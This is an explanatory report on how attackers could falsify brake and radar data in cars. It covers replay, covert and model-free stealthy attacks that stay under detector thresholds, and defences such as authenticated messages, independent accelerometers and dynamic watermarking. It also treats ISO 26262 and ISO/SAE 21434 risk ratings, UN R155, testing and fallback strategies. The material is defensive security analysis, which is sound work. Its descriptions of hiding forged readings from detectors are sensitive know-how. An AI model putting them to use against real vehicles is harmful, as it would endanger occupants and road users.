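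They also examined zero-dynamics attacks, which alter only the command, in a way that does not affect the measured values. In their simulation, this attack faded quickly and did not destabilise the car. Such an attack is impossible in their linear model if the car measures both its rate of turning and its sideways acceleration. It is also impossible in the simple braking model, because the car measures the deceleration that the attacker wants to change.

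The results apply only partly to brakes. The theory is the same, but a replay needs readings that match the current situation. The simulated car steered in a regular, repeating pattern, which makes matching easy. Stops last a few seconds and differ in speed and strength, so an attacker would need a recording of a very similar stop. Eslami and colleagues also report no alarm rates, so their study shows that the false readings look normal but not how often a practical detector would catch them.

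In October 2026, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed of Ohio State University published *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, which describes an attack that needs no model of the vehicle or the detector. They trained software on recordings of normal driving to generate false readings. In a test that connected truck hardware to a real-time simulation, the truck's speed deviated by about 8 km/h while the detector's value stayed below the alarm threshold. In a separate simulation, a car left its lane by 2.51 m without alerting any of five intrusion detectors. A related study from November 2026, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, found alarm rates close to normal.

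Part of the explanation is that small errors can add up. If a computer calculates speed by summing deceleration over time, a constant error of 0.1 m/s² produces a speed error of 8 km/h after 22 seconds, while the residual stays small and constant. For systems of this kind, ud din and colleagues prove that the damage can keep growing while the detector's evidence at each moment does not. A single stop is usually too short for the error to build up this way, but a long descent under light braking gives it enough time.

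Their attack did not target brakes. It works only if the vehicle is operating under conditions like those in the recordings and its network accepts messages without verifying the sender.

### Authenticated messages

A sender can prove its identity by attaching an authentication code, which it calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. To send a false deceleration, an attacker without the key would have to guess the code, and a four-byte code has about 4.3 billion possible values.

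The code alone does not stop a replay, because a recorded message still has its valid code. The sender therefore needs to include a counter or the time when calculating the code. The receiver can then reject a message that it has already received or that is too old.

A four-byte code takes up half of a classic CAN message's eight bytes before the counter is added. Nowdehi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that manufacturers had hardly adopted such schemes, because in-vehicle computers have limited resources and must work with older equipment. CAN FD, a newer version of the network, carries up to 64 bytes per message.

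Authentication verifies who sent a message but doesn't check whether its content is true. The wheel-speed attack from 2013 would pass authentication, because the sensor's reading was already wrong when the computer received it. Nowdehi and colleagues describe a more general attack, which reprogrammes the control unit that normally sends the message. The unit then sends false values at the right times and could sign them with its own key. Their detection software checks for changes in the pattern of message contents, and they tested it on a 2018 Volvo XC60 among other vehicles.

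Commands need the same protection as reports. Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the unified control and detection framework*, explain that replay and covert attacks stay hidden because a standard detector checks only the measured output. They also calculate a residual from the control signal, and one of their two designs encrypts the signals as well. They tested the method on a system of three tanks.

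The brake control module could return an authenticated copy of each command it receives. In the covert example, the controller would find that it had sent 3 m/s² but the module had received 1 m/s². This would not help if the attacker had reprogrammed the module, since the module could return a false copy.

### An accelerometer on a separate path

An accelerometer with its own wire to a second computer gives the detector a reading that an attacker on the main network can't change. If the network reports a deceleration of 3 m/s² and the accelerometer measures 1.5 m/s², one of them is wrong. Both values describe the same motion, so the comparison doesn't need the car's weight. It can therefore expose a false report even when the detector can't distinguish worn pads from a heavy load.

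If the reported value comes from the wheel speeds, the car must still account for the slope, using an estimate from a source the attacker does not control. Otherwise, the attacker can make the error in a false report look like the effect of a hill.

The second reading's path must stay separate until the detector makes its decision. If both readings pass through the brake control module, an attacker who controls the module can change both. The detector must also compare the two readings and use the result. Ud din and colleagues left some of the vehicle's sensors untouched and still avoided detection, because their software shaped the false readings to fit the remaining true ones. An accelerometer is a good choice because it measures the falsified quantity directly, which makes it hard to fit false readings to its true ones.

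### A random variation in the brake command

A replay works because the controller behaves predictably. Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that a false sensor programmed with the control rule does not need a recording. It can calculate each command, simulate how a healthy system would respond and add the usual kind of random noise. The controller cannot statistically distinguish this simulation from a real measurement.

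One way to detect a hidden brake fault is dynamic watermarking. The controller adds a small random variation to each command and keeps its values secret. If the measurements reported back to the controller are genuine, they must reflect that variation. Mo and Sinopoli earlier used a random signal in this way to detect replay attacks.

Suppose the brake controller adds or subtracts 0.2 m/s² at random during a stop. For each sample, the detector subtracts the original command from the report, then reverses the sign of the result if the variation was negative. With healthy brakes, the average of these values is 0.2 m/s². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², the standard error of an average over 100 independent samples is

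0.3/√100 = 0.03 m/s²

The average is therefore 0.2/0.03 = 6.7 standard errors from zero. Brakes at half strength follow only half the variation, so the average is 0.1 m/s², or 3.3 standard errors from zero. A replayed recording gives zero on average because its fluctuations are unrelated to the new variation.

If the detector raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.1 m/s², healthy brakes cause a false alarm in about one test in 2,300. A replay passes more often, in about one test in 360, because the old variation in the recording adds noise. Half-strength brakes have an expected average at the threshold, so the test misses them half the time. Raising the threshold to 0.15 m/s² reduces the miss rate to 5%, but healthy brakes then fail 5% of tests. With 400 samples, both error rates at this threshold drop to about 0.04%.

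A constant slope does not affect the average if positive and negative variations occur equally often. Extra load changes the average, so the method is better at showing whether a report is genuine than at measuring a small loss of braking force.

An attacker could try to restore the variation by doubling the report from half-strength brakes. Satchidanandan and Kumar's own tests would catch this because they compare variances, the squares of the standard deviations. In the example, the noise has a variance of 0.09 and the variation has a variance of 0.04. The first test subtracts both the command and the variation from the report, which should leave a variance of 0.09. The second subtracts only the command, which should leave 0.13. Doubling the report also doubles the noise, so the first test gives 0.36 instead of 0.09. A replay passes the second test but fails the first, which gives 0.17.

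Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a false sensor passes both tests indefinitely, the average power of the distortion it adds must be zero. In practice, a test has to end, so the designer chooses how much delay and how many false alarms to accept. The proof also requires an accurate model of how the system responds. A car's response changes with speed, temperature and load, so *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) extends the method to systems that change over time.

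*Resilient Control of Platooning Networked Robotic Systems via Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) applies dynamic watermarking to a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their speeds by radio. Each vehicle adds a private variation to its own speed command and looks for the effect in the measurements it receives from the others. In simulation, the vehicles detected false messages and switched to driving without radio. This is evidence that the method suits vehicles, but the simulation tested false messages rather than a hidden brake fault.

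### Time, comfort and wear

The main difficulty with brakes is collecting enough samples. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to follow each change, 100 independent samples take 20 seconds of braking. Reading the sensor more often doesn't help, because the extra readings repeat much of the same information. A stop from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² lasts 4.6 seconds and provides about 23 samples, so the test needs four or five such stops. The test can detect a replay that continues from one stop to the next, but not one that starts during an emergency.

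A smaller variation would be more comfortable, but detection would take longer. At ±0.1 m/s², the detector needs 400 samples for the same certainty, or 80 seconds of braking. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) likewise presents countermeasures that give up some control performance for better detection. A variation of 0.2 m/s² is 7% of the deceleration in a 3 m/s² stop. Passengers might feel it as a slight roughness, which a manufacturer would have to test on the road.

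The variation hardly affects pad wear, because the increases and decreases in force cancel out, but it makes the valves and pumps work more. A car that brakes 100 times a day for five seconds each time would make 2,500 additional pressure changes a day. Testing only one stop in ten would reduce this to 250 but delay detection. The controller should omit the variation in an emergency stop, when any reduction in braking lengthens the stopping distance.

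### An attacker who can observe the variation

The method works only if the attacker doesn't know the variation. If the controller sends the varied command over an unencrypted network, an attacker can read it and calculate a report that contains the right response. Encrypting the command or generating the variation inside the brake control module prevents this. The attacker could still try to recover the variation from the car's motion. In the example, the variation is 0.1 m/s² and the noise in each sample is 0.3 m/s², so the attacker would need a much less noisy measurement than the detector's.

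A covert attacker does not need to know the test signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a test signal does not change whether an undetectable attack exists, and Smith also states that test signals cannot reveal a covert attack. This does not contradict Satchidanandan and Kumar, because their proof assumes that the commands reach the brakes unchanged, and a covert attacker changes them.

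In the braking example, the attacker subtracts 2 m/s² from every command and adds 2 m/s² to every report. The variation in the commands still passes through the real brakes and appears unchanged in the reports, so the test still gives 6.7 standard errors. An accelerometer on its own wire would show that the car is slowing at about 1 m/s² instead of 3 m/s².

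## Rating the risk, testing for both failures and choosing a fallback

A false radar distance and a hidden brake fault use up the same stretch of road in front of an obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its computer expects the brakes to deliver 8 m/s². The stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 30²/(2·8) = 56.25 m

The computer adds a reserve of 10 m and orders full braking when the radar reads 66.25 m. If the true distance at that moment is d, the car reaches the obstacle at a speed of

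√(v² − 2·a·d)

A negative number under the root means that the car stops in time.

| Case | True distance | Deceleration | v² − 2·a·d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and brakes both correct | 66.25 m | 8 m/s² | 900 − 1,060 = −160 | Stops 10 m short |
| Radar reads 20 m too far | 46.25 m | 8 m/s² | 900 − 740 = 160 | Hits at 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| Brakes weaker than expected | 66.25 m | 5 m/s² | 900 − 662.5 = 237.5 | Hits at 15.4 m/s (55 km/h) |
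| Both errors | 46.25 m | 5 m/s² | 900 − 462.5 = 437.5 | Hits at 20.9 m/s (75 km/h) |

The car still has 18% of its kinetic energy when it hits the obstacle with the radar error alone, 26% with the brake fault alone, and 49% with both. The combination is slightly worse than the sum because the same reserve, which would absorb part of either error alone, has to cover both.

Both errors are realistic in size. Vennam and colleagues added 30 m to a radar's distance reading in their moving test. Schrade (2024), in *Safety Concepts for future Electromechanical Brake Systems*, simulated brake failures in four electric cars on a high-grip road. The cars could still decelerate at 3.8 to 4.5 m/s² after losing the front circuit and at 4.9 to 7.5 m/s² after losing the rear.

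If the car correctly estimated that its brakes could deliver only 5 m/s², it would calculate a stopping distance of 90 m and start braking at a radar reading of 100 m. With a correct radar, it would again stop 10 m short of the obstacle. With the 20 m radar error, it would have only 80 m left and would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) instead of 20.9 m/s. A car with healthy brakes and the same radar error would hit it faster, at 12.6 m/s, because it would start braking much later. An accurate estimate of braking ability removes the danger of the brake fault in this case, but not the effect of the forged return.

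### Rating a brake fault

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, regardless of how often the fault occurs. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means fewer than 90% of average drivers could avoid the harm.

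The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the system. For hazards rated at least S1, E1 and C1, adding the class numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the strictest level. A lower total needs only normal quality management.

The brake fault in the example leads to a crash at 55 km/h, so its severity is S3. The driver can do little once the brakes are at their limit, so controllability is C3. Exposure is low because drivers seldom brake that hard. Schrade, using fleet data from Bosch, puts braking at 5 m/s² from 40 km/h in class E1. The three ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A. If the fault also removed gentle braking, which every trip requires, exposure would be E4 and the result would be ASIL D.

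Other engineers rate a similar loss more strictly. In Schrade's comparison, two publications assign level B to brakes that can still decelerate the vehicle at between 2.44 and 6.5 m/s² if the driver is warned, and C if not. A third assigns C in both cases. An assessor should therefore ask for the assumptions behind a rating, particularly the data on how often drivers brake hard.

The exposure class also gives little information about how long a fault stays hidden. If a driver needs to brake harder than 5 m/s² once a year on average, a fault that lasts one day has a 0.3% chance of coinciding with such a stop, but one that lasts six months has a 39% chance. ISO 26262 has separate targets for revealing hidden faults in the electronics. Mechanical parts are outside its scope, as Schrade points out, although a broken shaft can disable a brake just as a failed processor can. An assessor who relies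 on the ASIL alone could therefore overlook a mechanical fault such as a leaking hose.

### Rating a forged return

A radar that receives a forged return has not malfunctioned, so the rating comes from a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity. The rating combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility. The impact levels are negligible, moderate, major and severe, and their criteria derive from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). Feasibility is rated very low, low, medium or high.

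The result is a risk value from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives 2 for very low feasibility, 3 for low, 4 for medium and 5 for high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which describes software for this kind of assessment, also lists 3 for a major impact with medium feasibility and for a moderate impact with high feasibility.

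One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to add points for the effort it requires, so a high total means low feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the standard's example values. The table shows them applied to a forged return that makes a stationary vehicle appear 20 m too far away. The levels are a judgement, as in any real assessment.

| Factor | First attacker | Attacker with a published method |
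|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the radar | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Custom-built: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 34 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium |
| Risk value for a severe impact | 2 | 4 |

Both columns describe the same radar and car, so the risk value doubles only because the state of published knowledge differs. The risk value also depends on the opportunity rating. If the second attacker can target any passing car, the opportunity may be easy (1 point), which lowers the total to 12 and raises the risk value to 5. If the attacker needs one particular car, the opportunity may be difficult (10 points), which gives a total of 21 and a risk value of 3.

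Breier and Hou found the same problem with physical attacks on a car's computers. One such attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker and the state of knowledge. Part of the cause is the scale for time, which jumps from 4 points for up to a month to 17 for up to six months.

A simpler method in the standard rates an attack's feasibility only by where the attack comes from: high for a network attack, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for a physical one. These categories fit radar badly. For a severe impact, the risk value is 4 if the assessor classes a roadside transmitter as "adjacent" but 2 if the assessor classes it as "physical".

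The cybersecurity standard also applies when someone hides a brake fault on purpose. Breier and Hou point out that owners can count as attackers of their own cars if they endanger others, for example by disabling a safety monitor. Suppose an owner suppresses a brake warning to avoid paying for a repair. If this takes a week of work (1 point), proficient skills (3), restricted knowledge (3), unlimited access (0) and standard equipment (0), the points add up to 7, so feasibility is high and the risk value is 5. It is reasonable to assume modest effort because the attackers used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function in seven of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined.

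### What the manufacturer has to show

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires such an assessment before a vehicle type can be sold in places that apply the regulation, including the European Union. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. This is the set of processes it uses to find, treat and monitor risks, from development until the last vehicles of a type leave the road. The manufacturer must also keep each risk assessment current and report on its monitoring at least once a year. A newly published method for forging radar returns should therefore prompt a new rating.

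An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Several concern brakes, such as falsified brake parameters, unauthorised changes to diagnostic data and malicious messages on the internal network. Others involve interfering with sensors or manipulating the information they collect, for instance by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

The annex does not mention radar. Under spoofing, it lists false messages from other vehicles or navigation satellites. A 2024 supplement was meant to improve the examples, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, but it did not add radar. A manufacturer must still consider "any other relevant risk", so the omission does not excuse it from assessing forged returns.

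For interference with sensors, the annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, which do nothing against a false echo. The manufacturer then has to find another suitable measure. For falsified driving and diagnostic data, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which would suit radar much better.

The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a vehicle by sampling. UNECE directs the authority to focus on risks that the assessment rated high, though not exclusively. A threat with a lower rating, such as a forged return with a risk value of 2, may therefore go untested, and the choice between 2 and 4 may depend on a single column of judgements.

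### The same risk value for detected and undetected attacks

The standard's points measure how hard an attack is to carry out, but not whether the car would detect it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, a study from Ohio State University, compares five attacks in a simulation of a car that keeps its lane automatically. All five received the highest risk value, 5, because each combined a severe impact with high feasibility. Seven monitors checked the data, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. One attack triggered an alarm in at most 2.4% of samples on any monitor. For the four cruder attacks, the best monitor raised an alarm in 66 to 100% of samples.

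The researchers propose adding detection to a formula from the standard:

R = 1 + I·F·E

I and F are the scores for impact and feasibility, and each is 2 in the highest class. E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. Without E, the formula gives 1 + 2·2 = 5 for all five attacks. Including E lowers the stealthy attack only to 4.9, but lowers the others to between 1.0 and 2.4.

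The objection to the standard is sound, and it does not depend on the simulation because it follows from the risk matrix. But the correction has a serious flaw, because it lowers the risk value of a detected attack as if the alarm prevented the harm. In the simulation, nothing responded to the alarms, and the four detected attacks still pushed the car out of its lane. One of them triggered alarms in 99.9% of samples and moved the car 25 m off course, yet its corrected risk value is 1.0. Lowering the value is justified only if the car also reacts in time.

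The correction could be misleading for forged radar returns. Sun and colleagues' learned detector recognised 98.9% of forged signals. With that rate, the formula would lower the risk value of a severe and highly feasible attack from 5 to 1.04, although nobody had measured the detector's false-alarm rate or connected the detector to the brakes.

A monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might have detected the stealthy attack. The simulation produced 1,000 samples a second and the attack lasted 9.6 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 96 alarms in that time, while 2.4% gives about 230. The difference is less conclusive than it looks, because samples a millisecond apart are closely related.

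The results do not apply directly to braking, because the attack falsified the car's position in its lane, not its distance from an obstacle or its deceleration. The simulation also covered only one lane change, by a 380 kg vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, with three sets of random noise.

### Testing the whole car

A rating rests on judgement, so an assessor should ask for test results before accepting a low one. Breier and Hou propose that a design receive no credit for resisting physical attacks until the required evidence exists. Applied to radar, this rule means a randomised sweep does not lower the feasibility rating until a test shows that it defeats forged returns on that radar.

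**Forged returns.** A radar target simulator is laboratory equipment that receives the radar's signal and returns it so that the radar reports an object at a chosen distance and speed. Testers can use one in a shielded room to add a ghost, hide a real object or shift its position. The whole car should be running because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, a sensor error matters only if it persists through fusion and the later stages. The assessor needs a record of each stage from the radar detection to the brake pressure. If the car ignores a ghost, the record shows whether the radar rejected the forged signal or the ghost was discarded later because the camera detected no object. In the second case, testers should repeat the test with the camera covered.

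The false object should appear in nearly every frame in some test runs and in only half the frames in others. Zhang and colleagues class an attack as fully continuous only if it succeeds in at least 90% of frames, but a tracker can fill in the frames that a less reliable attack misses. Runs should also last minutes rather than seconds, since Khan and colleagues count short evaluations among the main gaps in this research.

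Because the simulator alters the radar's own wave, a radar with a good check for forged returns may also reject simulated objects that stand in for real ones. Testers therefore need physical targets, such as a soft dummy car, to confirm that the check does not reject real obstacles.

Testers can induce a brake fault by isolating one hydraulic circuit, limiting the pump's pressure or fitting pads with less friction. They should weaken the brakes in steps, for example by a sixth, a third and a half, and repeat the tests with a loaded car and on a slope. The main result is how many stops the car needs before it estimates its braking ability correctly.

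Testers should measure sideways movement as well as stopping distance. In one of Schrade's simulations, a car that had lost one front brake could still slow at 6.6 m/s², but it pulled to one side. At 50 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² moved it about 0.45 m sideways even though the driver steered against it. Schrade rated this fault ASIL D, but only ASIL A in a car that redistributed the braking force.

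Testers should maintain each induced fault until the warning lamp lights and the ADS changes its driving. GM's forced leak test revealed an error in this sequence. Testers should also disconnect the lamp and interrupt the network messages to check that the car treats the missing information as a fault.

Testers should combine the two failures, because separate tests can miss a fallback for one that relies on the system affected by the other. For example, a car might respond to weak brakes by keeping a larger gap, but measure that gap with the deceived radar. In one series of tests, testers should introduce the brake fault first and give the car time to detect it before they forge the radar return. In a second series, the brake fault should begin during the emergency stop, so the car has no earlier stop in which to notice it.

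### Pass criteria and false-alarm limits

The stopping calculation provides a pass criterion. Let e be the largest radar error that the car might fail to detect, and a the lowest deceleration that it might have without knowing. Leaving out the delay before the brakes respond, the car has to start braking at a reading of at least

v²/(2a) + e

For a = 5 m/s² and e = 20 m, this is 110 m at 30 m/s. Suppose the car reliably detects radar errors above 5 m and any loss of more than one-sixth of its braking force. Then a is 6.7 m/s² and e is 5 m, so the car can wait until 72.5 m to brake, which is 37.5 m later. But the car in the example brakes at 66.25 m, so even with these detectors it could still hit the obstacle at 9.1 m/s (33 km/h). The assessor can ask the manufacturer for both detection limits and check whether the car's reserve covers radar errors and braking losses up to those limits.

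A few successful runs prove little. To show with 95% confidence that the car passes at least 95% of the time, it has to pass 59 runs without a failure. To show a pass rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, it has to pass 299. Testers can do that many runs in a laboratory, but on a track they will probably have to test only the most dangerous combinations.

A test track cannot reveal rare false alarms. Manufacturers can instead run the detection software in ordinary cars, without letting it control the car, and record when it would have acted. If the limit is one unnecessary emergency stop per million kilometres, the software has to cover about three million kilometres without signalling one to show that it meets the limit. A hundred cars that each drive 30,000 km would be enough, provided they also drive in rain, tunnels and dense traffic.

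The limit on false alarms should depend on how the car responds. If it only widens its following distance for a minute, a false alarm every day does little harm. If it lights a warning lamp, a false alarm every few weeks would teach drivers to ignore the lamp. Unnecessary emergency stops should be far rarer still.

### Choosing a fallback

**A larger gap** is the mildest response. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the car behind at only 5 m/s², the car behind needs an extra 34 m at 30 m/s, or about 1.1 seconds of travel. Increasing the gap by mistake does almost no harm. The extra gap does not help with a stationary obstacle that the car detects late, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into it. If the radar is suspect, the car has to measure the gap with another sensor.

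**A lower speed** helps against both failures, even if the car cannot identify which sensor is wrong. In the combined case, a car travelling at 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) instead of 30 m/s would only just stop in time if it still began braking at a reading of 66.25 m. On a motorway, however, it would then be about 30 km/h slower than the surrounding traffic, so it should slow gradually. At 1 m/s², the change takes 8.5 seconds and 219 m.

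Slower driving also makes other sources of braking more useful. An electric motor's braking is limited by its power, so it can brake harder at lower speeds. Schrade calculates that a small electric Renault could use its motor as a backup for weakened brakes if it stayed below 50 km/h. The battery cannot always absorb the energy, especially when cold or nearly full. About 29% of the maximum charging power is available 90% of the time, but only 12% is available 99% of the time.

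The parking brake is another backup. By Schrade's calculation, a parking brake that can hold a car on a 20% slope can also slow it at 1.9 m/s². Adding this to the 5 m/s² in the example gives 6.9 m/s² and a stopping distance of 65 m, so the car would stop about a metre short if its radar were correct. The parking brake adds this deceleration only if it still has power and acts on the wheels that have lost their normal braking.

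**Handing over to a driver** makes sense when the sensors disagree about something a person can easily see, such as whether the lane is empty. It is not an option in a driverless car. At 30 m/s, a car travels 300 m in the ten seconds a driver may need to look up and take control, so it has to slow down and keep driving safely in the meantime. A handover is less useful for a brake fault, since the driver cannot fix a leaking circuit.

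**A controlled stop** is the strongest response because it ends the car's exposure to both failures. It suits a serious brake fault or the loss of the last backup. Even weak brakes can usually slow the car at 2 m/s², which stops it from 30 m/s in 15 seconds and 225 m. Where the car stops matters more than how hard it brakes. A hard shoulder is much safer than a live lane, and a car in a tunnel may be safer driving out slowly before it stops. An attacker may want the car to stop, so a single suspicious radar reading should not trigger this response on its own.

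These choices can follow one another as the evidence grows.

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One stop is weaker than predicted | Larger gap, then a planned brake test |
| Several stops are weaker, or a backup has failed | Lower speed, finish the trip only if the remaining braking allows it |
| Camera reports an obstacle, radar does not | Brake for the obstacle |
| Radar reports a distant obstacle, camera clearly shows an empty lane | Slow gently while both sensors keep checking |
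| Radar reports an obstacle, camera cannot see the lane | Brake for the obstacle |
| Radar is suspect and the brakes are weak | Lower speed at once, then a controlled stop |

The fourth response works only while the obstacle is far enough away. Suppose the car in the example is unsure about the obstacle at 66.25 m and brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second before braking fully. If the obstacle is real, the car needs 65.4 m to stop instead of 56.25 m, which leaves less than 1 m of the original 10 m reserve.

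### When a false alarm causes the harm

Braking fully at once risks a rear-end collision. Suppose another car follows one second behind, also at 30 m/s, and its driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, the value Schrade uses for unexpected braking. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the second hits the first at a closing speed of 11 m/s (40 km/h). With a gap of two seconds, they do not collide. The slowdowns in the Tesla inquiry were much milder than full braking.

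The car can decide whether to brake by comparing the harm of missing a real obstacle with the harm of an unnecessary emergency stop. If missing the obstacle would do 100 times as much harm, braking is the better choice once the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds about 1%. If a car close behind makes an unnecessary stop far more dangerous and reduces the ratio to 5 to 1, that chance has to exceed about 17%. A rear sensor can therefore improve the decision even though it provides no information about the obstacle ahead.
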